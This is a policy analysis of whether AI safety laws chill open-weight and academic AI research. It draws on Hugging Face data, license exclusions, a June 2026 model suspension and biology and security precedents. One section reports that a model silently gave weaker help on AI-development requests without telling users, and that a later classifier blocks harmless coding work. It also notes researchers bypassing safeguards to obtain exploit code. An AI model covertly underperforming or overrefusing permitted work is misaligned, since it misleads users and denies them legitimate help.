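| Offers a tool for checking or supporting compliance | 117 | 3 | 35 |
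| Claims that the Act does not apply | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Reports an alleged violation | 3 | 15 | 0 |
| Total | 1,394 | 41 | 132 |

About one model card in 3,000 mentions the Act. Of the 1,012 that do, 955 address compliance or responsibility, usually in a sentence or short paragraph. Some owners declare that their model complies, while others say that users in the EU are responsible for following the Act. Few owners explain what they did to comply.

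The discussions show little sign that users police one another. One user opened 10 of the 15 threads that alleged a violation, and other people reported that user as spam in three of them.

The nine claims that the Act does not apply are the closest examples in the data of developers weighing their legal position in public. One owner argued that a model was not general-purpose because its training took fewer than 10²³ operations. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues point out that this number comes from the Commission's non-binding guidelines, not the Act. Still, the owner had found the most useful test available and published the model.

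One discussion describes the withdrawal of Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1, two image generators. Their owner announced that it had deprecated both models, partly "to get ahead of upcoming compliance requirements for the EU AI Act" and partly to tidy up its range of models. The owner did not specify in the announcement which requirement was the problem. One possibility is the rule that AI-generated images must carry a machine-readable mark. That rule started to apply in August 2026, with a grace period until December for systems already on the market.

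This is direct evidence that the Act contributed to a decision to stop offering open models, but it is a weak example of the chilling effect critics predicted. The owner was a company, the models were old, and the company had another reason to retire them. Researchers who had already downloaded the weights could keep using their copies.

### Three explanations for the silence

The simplest explanation for so few mentions is that the Act had little effect on most of the platform's users. Many repositories hold fine-tuned models, and the student in Helsinki from the earlier example had no duties as a general-purpose provider. Even developers who do have duties need not name the Act on a card. They could publish the required copyright policy and training data summary without mentioning it, and a search for "AI Act" would miss both.

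Another explanation is that developers do not know about the law. Documentation on Hugging Face is generally thin. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues cite earlier work that found model cards for fewer than half of the models on the platform, and a machine-readable license for only 37.8%. People who don't state a license may never have considered the AI Act. Some may also believe that uploading a model makes it open-source and exempts them from most of the paperwork, but the exemption depends on the license. These developers could be breaking the law without having been deterred by it.

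Some developers may also have withdrawn without saying so. If a group trained a model and kept it private, this data would not show it. The study also does not cover gated repositories, which require people to accept conditions before downloading anything, and the researchers suggest that some owners may use gating to comply with the Act. The researchers could not retrieve commit histories for about 66,000 model repositories because the owners had deleted them, gated them or made them private, and that is about 65 times the number of models whose cards mention the Act. Most of those owners probably had ordinary reasons, such as cleaning up failed experiments, but the study cannot distinguish them from owners who feared a fine.

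The first two explanations probably account for most of the silence, since most of the 3 million models would not create any duties for the people who uploaded them. But the Act could still have seriously affected the few groups that train general-purpose models from scratch. If 400 university groups had planned such models and 100 of them gave up because of the Act, a quarter of those projects would be lost, but the platform would have only 0.003% fewer models.

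Mojica-Hanke and colleagues conclude instead that Hugging Face should check repositories automatically and offer templates, because they see a large gap between what people publish and what they document. The gap may be smaller than it looks, because they did not establish how many of the repositories had any duties under the Act. An automatic check that collected the training compute and showed fine-tuners when they had no duties would remove the kind of doubt that deters people, but one that required every student to add a compliance statement could create that doubt.

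### Licenses that exclude Europe

Some companies publish a model's weights but do not let Europeans use them. In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4, a family of multimodal models, which process images as well as text. According to IO+'s *European Union excluded from Llama 4 multimodal models* (2025), the license grants no rights to people living in the EU or companies headquartered there. Europeans can still use services from outside the EU that are built on Llama 4.

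A researcher in Bologna could therefore put questions to a Llama 4 chatbot run from California, but she would have no license to download the weights, fine-tune them or study the model's internal workings. A partner in Toronto would have to do those parts of the project. The loss matters because the smaller Llama 4 model can run on a single high-end GPU, which a university laboratory can afford to rent. The AI Act's research exemptions would not help her, because the obstacle is a private license, and Meta can refuse permission for research that the Act allows.

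IO+ writes that the exclusion "seems to be motivated by" the AI Act, but this is the outlet's inference, not a statement by Meta. Earlier events suggest that data protection law was at least part of the reason. In July 2024, a year before the duties for general-purpose models applied, Meta said it would keep its multimodal models out of the EU, blaming an unpredictable regulatory environment. Its dispute with European regulators at the time was about training on people's Facebook and Instagram posts, which falls under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. Meta kept licensing its text-only Llama models in Europe. This distinction would make little sense if the AI Act had been the main worry, because a general-purpose model has the same duties under the Act whether or not it can process images.

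The AI Act may still have contributed, because by April 2025 its duties were four months from taking effect. Llama's license requires very large companies to negotiate separate terms, so Meta would not have qualified for the open-source exemption and would have had to provide the full documentation.

Tencent, a Chinese technology company, has gone further by excluding the EU, the United Kingdom and South Korea from its community license for Hunyuan-7B, a text model from July 2025. The European Open Source AI Index's *Hunyuan* (2026) lists the model's weights and training code as publicly available under that license. The United Kingdom has a privacy law closely modeled on the GDPR but nothing equivalent to the AI Act, so the AI Act alone cannot explain these exclusions.

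Which law caused the exclusion matters a great deal for policy, even though it makes no practical difference to the Italian researcher. If Meta's concern was the GDPR, repealing the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models would not have given her a license. Critics who cite Llama 4 as an example of harm from AI safety rules are probably attributing too much of the exclusion to the AI Act.

Excluded researchers could also turn to other models, such as Apertus or the open models of the French company Mistral. These are good substitutes for someone who needs a capable model to build on, but they don't help someone who wants to test a published claim about Llama 4.

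### Open releases since the laws took effect

Developers have continued to release capable open-weight models, many of them from China. In a September 2026 report cited in Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Mozilla estimated that the best open-weight models were just over four months behind the leading closed American ones, a smaller gap than before.

Most open releases in the United States provide no evidence about the effect of SB 53, because the law does not cover them. The Allen Institute for AI's Olmo 3 models, for example, are far below the law's threshold. The institute therefore has no duties under the law, and it would be no surprise if it kept publishing models of this size.

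The same applies to many models from companies with large revenues, such as Meta and Nvidia. A company can train a closed model above the threshold of 10²⁶ operations and an open one below it, and SB 53 requires a release report only for the closed one. A decision to withhold the weights of a model above the threshold would be much more informative, particularly if the company had published the weights of its earlier flagship models. Even then, an outsider would need to know why the company had changed its mind.

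Apertus is a better test of the European rules, which can apply to it although its developers are Swiss. The team published an updated version in 2026, after the duties had begun to apply. The developers state that they took the Act's transparency obligations into account, and Mojica-Hanke and colleagues found a discussion in which one user thanked the developers for this. However, this large academic project had millions of GPU-hours on a national supercomputer, and a doctoral student with one server might still decide not to publish.

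It is hard to learn much about the effect of regulation from the total number of releases, because companies also have commercial motives. Competition from cheap Chinese models might lead an American company to publish more weights, so that developers do not switch to Chinese systems, or fewer, so that competitors cannot copy its methods. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, a group that campaigns against monopolies, told Tom's Hardware that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic "don't have huge moats", meaning that little protects them from cheaper competitors. A company in that position has good reason to keep its best weights private regardless of regulation.

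Falling computing prices also distort the count. If prices halve, more groups can afford to train models with over 10²³ operations, so the number of such models may rise even if the Act leads some groups to stay below that threshold. The law, competition and prices all changed in the same two years, so neither a rise nor a fall in the count shows whether the law did damage.

### The loss of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

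Researchers also rely on closed models, which run on a company's servers. In June 2026, many researchers lost access to a new model overnight. Three different restrictions were involved, and people often discuss them together.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. The two models share the same weights. Fable 5 had extra safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 was for a small group of approved organizations that defend software against attack. On June 12, the US government issued an export control directive that barred foreign nationals from using either model.

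| | Limits on AI development | Government directive | General shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decided | Anthropic | US government | Anthropic |
| When | From June 9; changed after June 11 | June 12 to June 30 | June 12 to July 1 |
| Who lost access | Anyone asking Fable 5 for help to build frontier language models | Foreign nationals anywhere, including Anthropic's own employees | Every user of both models |
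| Stated reason | Avoid speeding up AI development by others | National security | No reliable way to check nationality at once |

#### The company's own limits

When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it also limited the help it would give to people building large language models, although no law required this. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) lists pretraining pipelines, distributed training infrastructure and AI chip design as examples of restricted work. The company was concerned about speeding up other developers whose models might pose similar risks without similar safeguards, though it said it was uncertain how severe this danger was.

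At first, users could not see these limits. Fortune (2026) reports that the model would still respond to such a request, but less effectively and without telling the user. Researchers objected strongly. An AI researcher who received bad advice about a training run could not have known whether the model was incapable or the company had held it back, and any test of the model's abilities on such tasks would have been unreliable. Within two days, Anthropic apologized and said it would make the limits visible by sending flagged requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and telling the user. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed the change but thought the company should drop this category of refusals entirely.

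Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic. That figure covers all of its users, most of whom never train a model. For a group like the Apertus team, which builds pretraining pipelines, the limits could affect a large share of its technical questions. A student who fine-tunes a small model should rarely notice the limits.

#### The government's order

The directive followed a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They prompted the model to identify several software vulnerabilities, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic, which was defending its own product, argues in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that this was routine defensive work. It says that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. The company's June 12 statement,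 quoted in Willison's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), says the government's letter gave no specific details of its concern.

The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the directive as the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model. It covered foreign nationals inside the United States as well as abroad, because export law can treat giving a foreign national access to controlled technology as an export even if nothing leaves the country. If a professor in Texas had two American doctoral students and three from other countries, the directive alone would have cut off only the three foreign students. To keep the two Americans online, the university would have had to control access by nationality, including access through any software that sent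 requests to the model automatically.

#### The shutdown

Anthropic could not check its users' nationality immediately, so it suspended both models for everyone, and all five students lost access. This was the company's decision, but it is hard to see how else it could have avoided risking a violation that evening. Its other models stayed available, so the students could still use Opus 4.8. They could also have run an open-weight model on their own server, and neither the company nor the government could have switched it off.

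On June 26, the government allowed a set of American organizations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on June 30, 18 days after imposing them (Axios, *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5*, 2026), and Fable 5 returned the next day. According to Stanciuc's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (2026), Anthropic agreed in exchange to look for and fix security risks, help develop standards for future models, and report malicious activity to the government.

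#### Effects on research

For most researchers, this was a loss of access rather than a chilling effect. The government acted under its export control powers, not SB 53 or the EU AI Act. The closest comparison is the FRONTIER Act's proposed power to suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, but that bill would give developers a right to a hearing.

The order may have had a chilling effect on security research. In Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026), Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, says the government "set a precedent that American models can't do defensive security research". Dozens of other security leaders warned that the decision could weaken American defenses. They predicted that companies would stop building tools that find vulnerabilities so that defenders can repair them. Stamos's wording is too strong now that Fable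 5 is back.

Anthropic did change its behavior in the way they feared, though on a smaller scale. It trained a new classifier, an automated filter that blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time. Anthropic acknowledges that the filter flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. If the company is right that the original behavior was harmless, it now blocks useful work to prevent very little harm, which is the kind of overcaution Calfee and Craswell's model predicts when a company faces a large loss and does not know where the authorities will draw the line. If the government was right about the danger, more of the blocking is justified.

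The episode could also discourage people from looking for weaknesses. The Amazon researchers found a flaw and reported it, and within days the model was offline around the world. Other researchers might hesitate to report a minor flaw if they believed this could happen again, and companies might become less willing to let outsiders test their models. Both effects are plausible, but there is no evidence so far that either has happened. Anthropic instead opened a program for outside researchers to report flaws.

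Anthropic blames part of the confusion on the lack of an agreed way to judge how serious such a flaw is. It is drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, based on four criteria: how much the flaw adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort an attacker needs, and how easily others could discover it. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon finding would score low on the first criterion because older models could do the same. A shared scale might reduce overcaution if the government agreed to use it. Otherwise, companies would still not know what might trigger another order.

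### Studies that could settle the question

Researchers could look for a chilling effect around the EU's thresholds. They would estimate each open model's training compute from its parameters and tokens, then count the models just below and just above 10²³ operations. Suppose the pattern from earlier years predicts 40 models in each group. If they find 55 below and 25 above, developers probably made 15 models smaller to stay under the threshold. If they find 40 below and 25 above, there are 15 fewer models than predicted, as there would be if developers had withheld them.

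This would work best where developers take the threshold seriously. The 10²³ threshold is only a guideline, and few people may know about it. The 10²⁵ threshold is in the Act itself and brings much heavier duties, but so few developers come near it that a difference of two or three models could be due to chance. Developers who want to avoid attention may also stop publishing the figures that the estimate depends on.

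Another approach is to compare developers in the EU with developers elsewhere, before and after August 2025. Suppose European groups published 50 general-purpose models in the year before and 60 in the year after, while groups elsewhere went from 200 to 300. If European output had also grown by 50%, it would have reached 75 models, so there would be a shortfall of 15 even though the European total rose.

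This comparison could understate the Act's effect, because the Act also covers foreign developers who place models on the EU market and may have deterred a group in Toronto too. Some Europeans may also have changed their plans in 2024, when the law passed, which would lower the "before" figures. Changes in European research funding could distort the result in either direction. To check for this, researchers could see whether the same European groups also published fewer small models, which the rules for general-purpose models do not cover. A decline in both would suggest that funding was the cause, while a decline only in the larger models would suggest that the Act was.

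Neither design would identify the people who held back. Conference papers could help, because a group that trains a model often publishes a paper about it even if it keeps the weights private. For every paper that reports training a general-purpose model, researchers could check whether the weights appeared within six months. If the share fell from 70% to 55% among European groups and stayed level elsewhere, they would have a list of authors to ask. This method would find people whom a search of Hugging Face would miss, though not those who abandoned a project before writing anything.

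The American laws are harder to study statistically because few developers train models above 10²⁶ operations. Researchers would have to examine individual companies' decisions, ideally with internal documents showing what each company planned to publish before a law was proposed and why it changed its plans.

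## Measured effects of comparable rules on other research

Restrictive rules in other fields have been in place long enough for researchers to measure some of their effects. The best evidence comes from biology, where the US government tightened access to dangerous pathogens and limited its funding for research on human embryonic stem cells.

### Dangerous pathogens

In 1995, an Ohio man with ties to a white supremacist group ordered three vials of plague bacteria from a scientific supplier. No law prohibited the purchase. According to Morse in *Pathogen Security* (2015), the case led to rules requiring laboratories to register before shipping or receiving certain pathogens and toxins, known as select agents. Morse is not a neutral judge of these rules, because he co-chaired the committee that drew up their framework.

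After letters containing anthrax killed five people in 2001, Congress imposed much stricter rules. The USA PATRIOT Act set a prison sentence of up to ten years for possessing a biological agent without a justification such as genuine research. A 2002 law required laboratories to register if they merely possessed a select agent, and required everyone who handled one to pass a government security check. By the end of 2012, more than 400 facilities were registered and over 13,000 people had approval.

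*Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act* (Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2010) compared American research on anthrax and Ebola before and after 2002, using *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium the laws did not cover, as a control. The numbers of papers, authors and participating institutions all rose. But government funding also rose sharply after the 2001 attacks, so the growth does not show that the laws were harmless. Without the laws, the same money might have produced more research.

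The cost per paper gives a rough idea of how much more. The table uses the figures for papers per million dollars of funding that Morse quotes from the study, and the last three columns are calculated from them.

| Organism | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | After 2002 | Funding per paper before | After | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | $59,000 | $333,000 | 5.7 times |
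| Ebola | 14 | 6 | $71,000 | $167,000 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella* (unregulated) | 26 | 17 | $38,000 | $59,000 | 1.5 times |

The Scientist's *Biosecurity laws hobble research* gives the same anthrax figures. Papers on *Klebsiella*, the unregulated bacterium, also became more expensive, so the laws cannot explain the whole increase. If the cost of anthrax and Ebola papers would otherwise have risen at the same rate, the additional increase was about 3.7 times for anthrax and 1.5 times for Ebola.

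Even these adjusted figures probably overstate the effect of the laws. Morse points out that the study did not account for the type of research, or for the rising cost of laboratory animals and of animal experiments in high-security laboratories. He also mentions that universities were making researchers pay more of their salaries from grants, but that trend should have affected *Klebsiella* researchers too. A sudden rise in funding can also make a field look inefficient for a few years, because papers are published well after the money is received. Since the figures are averages for two periods, they do not show whether costs fell again once laboratories had finished their security upgrades.

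Morse cites a survey from 2004 and 2005 in which about 40% of select agent researchers said they had spent research funds on security upgrades, and over 20% said the rules affected their ability to collaborate. Laboratories with the most dangerous agents now need three physical barriers, an intrusion detection system and a plan for screening visitors. A small laboratory cannot avoid most of these costs by doing fewer experiments.

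#### Effects on people

Dias and colleagues found that authors left select agent research at a higher rate after 2002, while the rate among *Klebsiella* researchers did not rise. The rules may have driven people out, but the field had also attracted many newcomers. Morse suggests that some of those who left may have been graduate students who changed fields after finishing their degrees. A field that takes in more students will tend to lose more of them a few years later.

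The change in international collaboration looks more like a chilling effect. American scientists published more papers with foreign colleagues on Ebola but fewer on anthrax, and the decline for anthrax was in research that did not involve possessing live, virulent bacteria. The strictest rules applied to possession, so they placed few restrictions on this research. Scientists may have avoided foreign partners because they were unsure what the rules covered. But the study did not establish whether difficulty in getting export licenses contributed, and the increase for Ebola suggests that the rules did not deter foreign collaboration in general.

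A count of papers would miss some possible losses. Morse reports that two microbiologists, Casadevall and Relman, suggested that many curators destroyed their microbe collections rather than register them. Nobody knows how many collections disappeared this way, and some may have closed for lack of money. Destroying a unique strain is permanent, whereas a laboratory that decides not to upload a model can usually upload it later.

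Sutton (2009), in *Survey Finds Biodefense Researcher Anxiety*, asked 509 lead researchers in biodefense about the rules and received 198 replies. On a scale from 1 to 5, 64% rated their worry about accidentally breaking the rules and damaging their careers at 3 or more. 84% rated their worry about injury or death at work at 3 or less, although many handled deadly pathogens. Sutton counts the middle score as high for the first question and low for the second, which exaggerates the contrast. The survey also left out anyone who had already given up biodefense research.

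Over 93% of these researchers thought the government should regulate select agents, and 88% wanted more specific rules on biosafety training, where the law required only "appropriate" training. The list of select agents made it fairly clear who had to comply, but those people still did not know what would satisfy an inspector. A compute threshold has the same limitation, since developers can use it to determine whether an AI law covers them but not how much testing is enough.

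Nearly six in ten respondents said they would call an anonymous hotline with legal questions, and Sutton's center set one up in 2008. A similar service would be a cheap way to help a student find out whether the EU AI Act applies to her model without identifying herself to the authority that could fine her.

The 2005 select agent regulations imposed the same controls on every listed agent, which critics said made it hard to study the less dangerous ones. In 2010, President Obama ordered officials to identify the agents with the greatest potential for misuse, and a federal panel chose 13 for stricter security. Recent AI laws had similar tiers from the start, so the early experience of pathogen laboratories may be a poor guide to how those laws will work.

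### Stem cell funding

Researchers at the University of Wisconsin first isolated human embryonic stem cells in 1998. These cells can turn into any type of cell in the body, which made them promising for medicine, but obtaining them meant destroying embryos. In August 2001, President George W. Bush announced that the federal government would fund research only on cell lines that already existed. Scientists could still study newer lines with non-federal funding.

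The policy technically expanded funding, since the government had not funded such research before. But the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, had invited proposals in 2000, and many scientists had expected more generous support. They also thought the newer cell lines had more scientific potential. The policy's effect therefore depended on scientists' earlier plans. Such plans also matter for AI laws, because a bill can change them before it takes effect, and a weaker final version may come as a relief.

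In *Growing Stem Cells*, Furman, Murray and Stern (2012) estimated what American scientists would have produced without the policy. They counted the yearly citations to 16 important papers on human embryonic stem cells, counting citing papers led by American authors separately from those led by authors elsewhere. For comparison, they did the same for 56 important papers on RNA interference, a method for switching off genes. RNA interference was also a 1998 breakthrough that began in the United States, but the policy did not affect it.

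As a simplified example, suppose that before the policy, American and foreign groups each published 100 follow-on papers a year on RNA interference and 100 on stem cells. A few years later, foreign groups publish 200 on each, while American groups publish 160 on RNA interference and still only 100 on stem cells. The RNA interference figures suggest that foreign output would have grown faster even without the policy, so the expected number of American stem cell papers is 160 rather than 200. American groups therefore published 60 fewer stem cell papers than expected, a shortfall of 37.5%, although their output never fell.

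Furman and colleagues found a shortfall of 35–40%, close to the one in this example. Most of it occurred between 2001 and 2003, and American research recovered between 2004 and 2007. Scientists at elite American universities recovered almost completely. The shortfall was also smaller for American papers with foreign coauthors than for purely American ones, so the lasting losses were concentrated among researchers at less prestigious universities and those without partners abroad.

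The authors also interviewed stem cell researchers and concluded that elite universities had found other sources of money, and that working with someone in a less restrictive country also allowed researchers to stay in the field. This explanation is plausible, but the citation data can't confirm it because they show only who recovered.

#### What AI researchers could learn from the method

Furman and colleagues did not use research on adult or animal stem cells as their control group, even though the policy did not limit its funding. A scientist who could not get money for human embryonic cells might well have switched to mouse cells. The policy could therefore have increased research in the control group, making the damage look larger than it was.

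A study of the EU AI Act could make the same mistake by using small models as an unaffected comparison group. If a university group reduces a planned model from 2 × 10²³ operations to 8 × 10²² to stay below the Commission's guideline, there is one fewer general-purpose model and one more small one, so the study would count the change twice. A better control might be models that the general-purpose rules do not cover and that the same people are unlikely to build instead, such as weather models.

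Citations reveal work that builds on earlier papers, but they can also miss entirely new lines of research, as the authors acknowledge. For AI, researchers could count fine-tuned versions of a model as well as citations. If a company no longer published weights, fine-tuned versions of its new models would stop appearing at once, while papers mentioning those models might continue as before.

#### Who suffers most

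The stem cell results seem to support the fear that restrictions harm small institutions most. This makes sense when the government withdraws money, because a rich university can replace it. Liability may have the opposite effect, because a rich university has more to lose in a lawsuit. Compliance costs are closer to the stem cell case, because a rich university can pay them more easily.

Working with foreign partners would also help AI researchers less than biologists. An American biologist could do part of a project in Britain under British rules, but a European laboratory cannot necessarily avoid the EU AI Act by asking a partner in Toronto to upload their joint model, since the Act covers foreign providers too. To stay outside the Act, the partner might have to exclude European users, including the laboratory's colleagues elsewhere in Europe.

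### Political scrutiny of grants

The stem cell policy withheld money, but Kempner (2008), in *The Chilling Effect*, studied a dispute in which scientists lost no funding. In July 2003, Representative Patrick Toomey proposed canceling five NIH grants, four of them for research on sexual behavior. The House rejected his proposal by two votes. That October, congressional staff sent the NIH a list of more than 250 grants, mostly on similar subjects. A conservative lobbying group later said it had compiled the list, and Republicans said they had sent it by mistake. The NIH reviewed the grants anyway, defended all of them and continued the funding.

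Kempner interviewed 30 of the 162 scientists whose grants had come under attack, then sent a survey to all of them. In 2006, 82 replied.

| Reported response | Share of the 82 respondents |
|---|---|
| Removed controversial words from later grant applications | 51% |
| Became more likely to seek funding outside the NIH | 25% |
| Dropped a study or chose not to renew it | 17% |
| Reframed a study to make it less politically sensitive | 7% |
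| Changed jobs, left the country or left academic research | 5% (four people) |

Most respondents who removed words said they had changed only the description of their research. One, for example, called sex workers "women at risk". The more serious losses are in the third row. According to the paper's abstract, a quarter of respondents eliminated entire topics, but in the detailed results the figure is about a quarter only if it includes those who reframed their studies as well as those who dropped them.

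The study had no control group, so some of these scientists might have dropped their projects anyway. They were also recalling decisions from two or three years earlier. Kempner says that the study cannot prove that the controversy caused the changes. The people who replied may also have been atypical. Three scientists declined to take part because they feared someone might subpoena their answers, while eight were enthusiastic about the study.

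The 17% who dropped studies were about 14 people. Even if none of the 80 scientists who didn't reply had dropped anything, those 14 would be about 9% of everyone whose grants came under attack. If their explanations are accurate, the dispute led them to abandon some research even though nobody lost a grant.

The controversy also strengthened some scientists' commitment. About 10% said they felt pride when they saw their names on the list, and another 37% felt pride mixed with anxiety and anger. But even scientists who saw the list as a badge of honor avoided certain words in their applications, which can make their work harder to find.

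Chilling effects are hard to measure when people also change what they disclose. Kempner could not use the NIH's database to check whether grants for research on sexuality had declined, because applicants had removed the words she would have searched for. Similarly, if AI developers stopped publishing parameter counts, the number of models known to exceed a threshold might fall even if developers were still building just as many.

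Kempner's results are the best support here for the claim that people can hold back even when they face no legal penalty. But the scientists she studied knew that politicians had singled out their grants, and they needed the NIH to fund their next projects. A student who reads about an AI bill faces a much less personal threat. Closer parallels would be a legislator who named particular university models as dangerous, or a funder that began asking applicants whether they planned to publish model weights.

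### Computer security research

Security researchers look for flaws in other people's products, and the makers do not always welcome it. Companies can invoke their software license terms, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (which restricts breaking digital locks) or the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (the main federal law against unauthorized access to computers). Teaching slides from MIT also list non-disclosure agreements, state computer laws and export controls. These legal risks are much closer than a funding cut to what critics fear for AI, because researchers could be sued or prosecuted for work that may make everyone safer.

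In *Quantifying the Pressure of Legal Risks on Third-party Vulnerability Research* (2017), Gamero-Garrido, Savage and colleagues noted that the well-known cases of legal action against security researchers are only anecdotes. To get more systematic evidence, they asked companies for permission to study their products. This test is useful because it also covers companies that have never threatened anyone. A refusal would show that a researcher who went ahead was taking a legal risk, though not whether the risk would stop her. Researchers could similarly ask AI companies whether outsiders may try to bypass a model's safeguards.

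Interviews give a better idea of what individual researchers do. Help Net Security's *How security researchers deal with risks stemming from their activities* describes people who were often unsure what they could legally do when they connected to someone else's system. Some reported flaws through intermediaries, and others did not publish them. They feared the law, but they also wanted to protect third parties and their own reputations. Even with complete legal immunity, a responsible researcher might keep the details of a flaw private if it would let strangers open thousands of hospital doors.

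Governments have started to protect good-faith security research, which aims to find and fix flaws rather than exploit them. In the preamble to the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU urges member states to address researchers' exposure to criminal liability. *Accepted Practices for Good-Faith Security Research* lists four member states that have passed laws to protect such work within set limits: Belgium, Malta, the Netherlands and Portugal. Whether researchers have a legal defense may therefore depend on which member state they work in.

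Elsewhere, researchers' protection often depends on authorities choosing not to enforce the law against them. Researchers interviewed for an article in Lawfare doubted that recent improvements would last, because many rest on informal decisions or non-binding guidance. European AI developers have similar grounds for doubt, since the Commission's guidelines on the AI Act are not binding either. Security researchers' experience suggests that informal decisions and non-binding guidance help less than an exemption in the law itself, especially for someone planning several years ahead.

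### Applying the results to AI

The pathogen rules applied to every American laboratory that possessed a listed agent, and the stem cell policy applied to everyone who wanted federal money for the newer cell lines. The American state AI laws, by contrast, exempt almost everyone in the field. The effects of the earlier rules are large enough to take seriously, but they don't justify predicting that AI safety laws will reduce open or academic research by 35–40% or make it several times as expensive.

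Suppose developers publish 10,000 open models a year, 20 of them above a law's compute threshold. If the law stopped 40% of the models it covered, the public would lose eight, or 0.08% of the total. If a rule stopped 40% of all models, the public would lose 4,000. Losing the eight could still matter a great deal if they were the models other researchers most wanted to use. Most of the harm would then come from lost access, and the stem cell study would again be a poor comparison, because scientists could still buy or share cell lines that the government would not fund.

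The pathogen studies are more relevant to the European rules, which could affect a large share of the few university groups that train language models from scratch. But for open-source developers whose models fall below the systemic-risk threshold, a copyright policy and data summary should cost far less than a secure laboratory.

People may hold back even when a law does not cover them, which makes its exemptions less effective. The decline in foreign collaboration on anthrax research and the dropped grants in Kempner's survey both suggest that caution can extend beyond what a rule formally covers. Neither finding can be used to estimate the size of this effect among AI developers, nor can the few references to the AI Act on Hugging Face.

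Early studies of an AI law could also mislead. The stem cell shortfall was concentrated in the first three years, so a study of the first two years might find a real decline that later disappears. It might also miss a decline that has not yet appeared. Furman and colleagues allowed six months to a year between the start of a stem cell project and its publication, and SB 53 has been in force for about that long.

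Public funding could completely hide a decline caused by regulation. Pathogen research grew under strict rules because its funding grew too. If California paid for CalCompute, academic output might rise even if the state's safety law had discouraged some projects. The funding would benefit researchers, but it would make the law's chilling effect look smaller than it was.

The table compares the four cases with AI model laws. The last two rows describe the AI laws themselves.

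| Case | Source of pressure | Who is affected | Clarity of scope | Fixed cost | Likeness to AI model laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pathogen rules | Registration, security checks, criminal penalties | Every laboratory with a listed agent | Clear list, vaguer duties | High | Moderate: similar kind of duty, much wider coverage |
| Stem cell policy | Loss of federal funding | Everyone seeking federal money for newer cell lines | Clear | High for those who needed separate funding | Low: no liability or reporting duties |
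| Grant scrutiny | Public criticism, fear of losing future grants | 162 scientists directly | Vague | Low | Low as a rule, higher as an example of fear without penalties |
| Security research | Lawsuits and prosecution | Anyone who tests products without permission | Vague | Low until a dispute begins | Low for reporting laws, high for liability proposals such as the AI LEAD Act |
| American state AI laws | Reporting duties, civil penalties for the largest developers | Developers above 10²⁶ operations | Clear | Low for small developers, higher for large ones | – |
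| EU rules for general-purpose models | Documentation duties, fines | Most developers above about 10²³ operations, with exemptions | Unclear for academic publication | Modest for open-source models, high above 10²⁵ operations | – |
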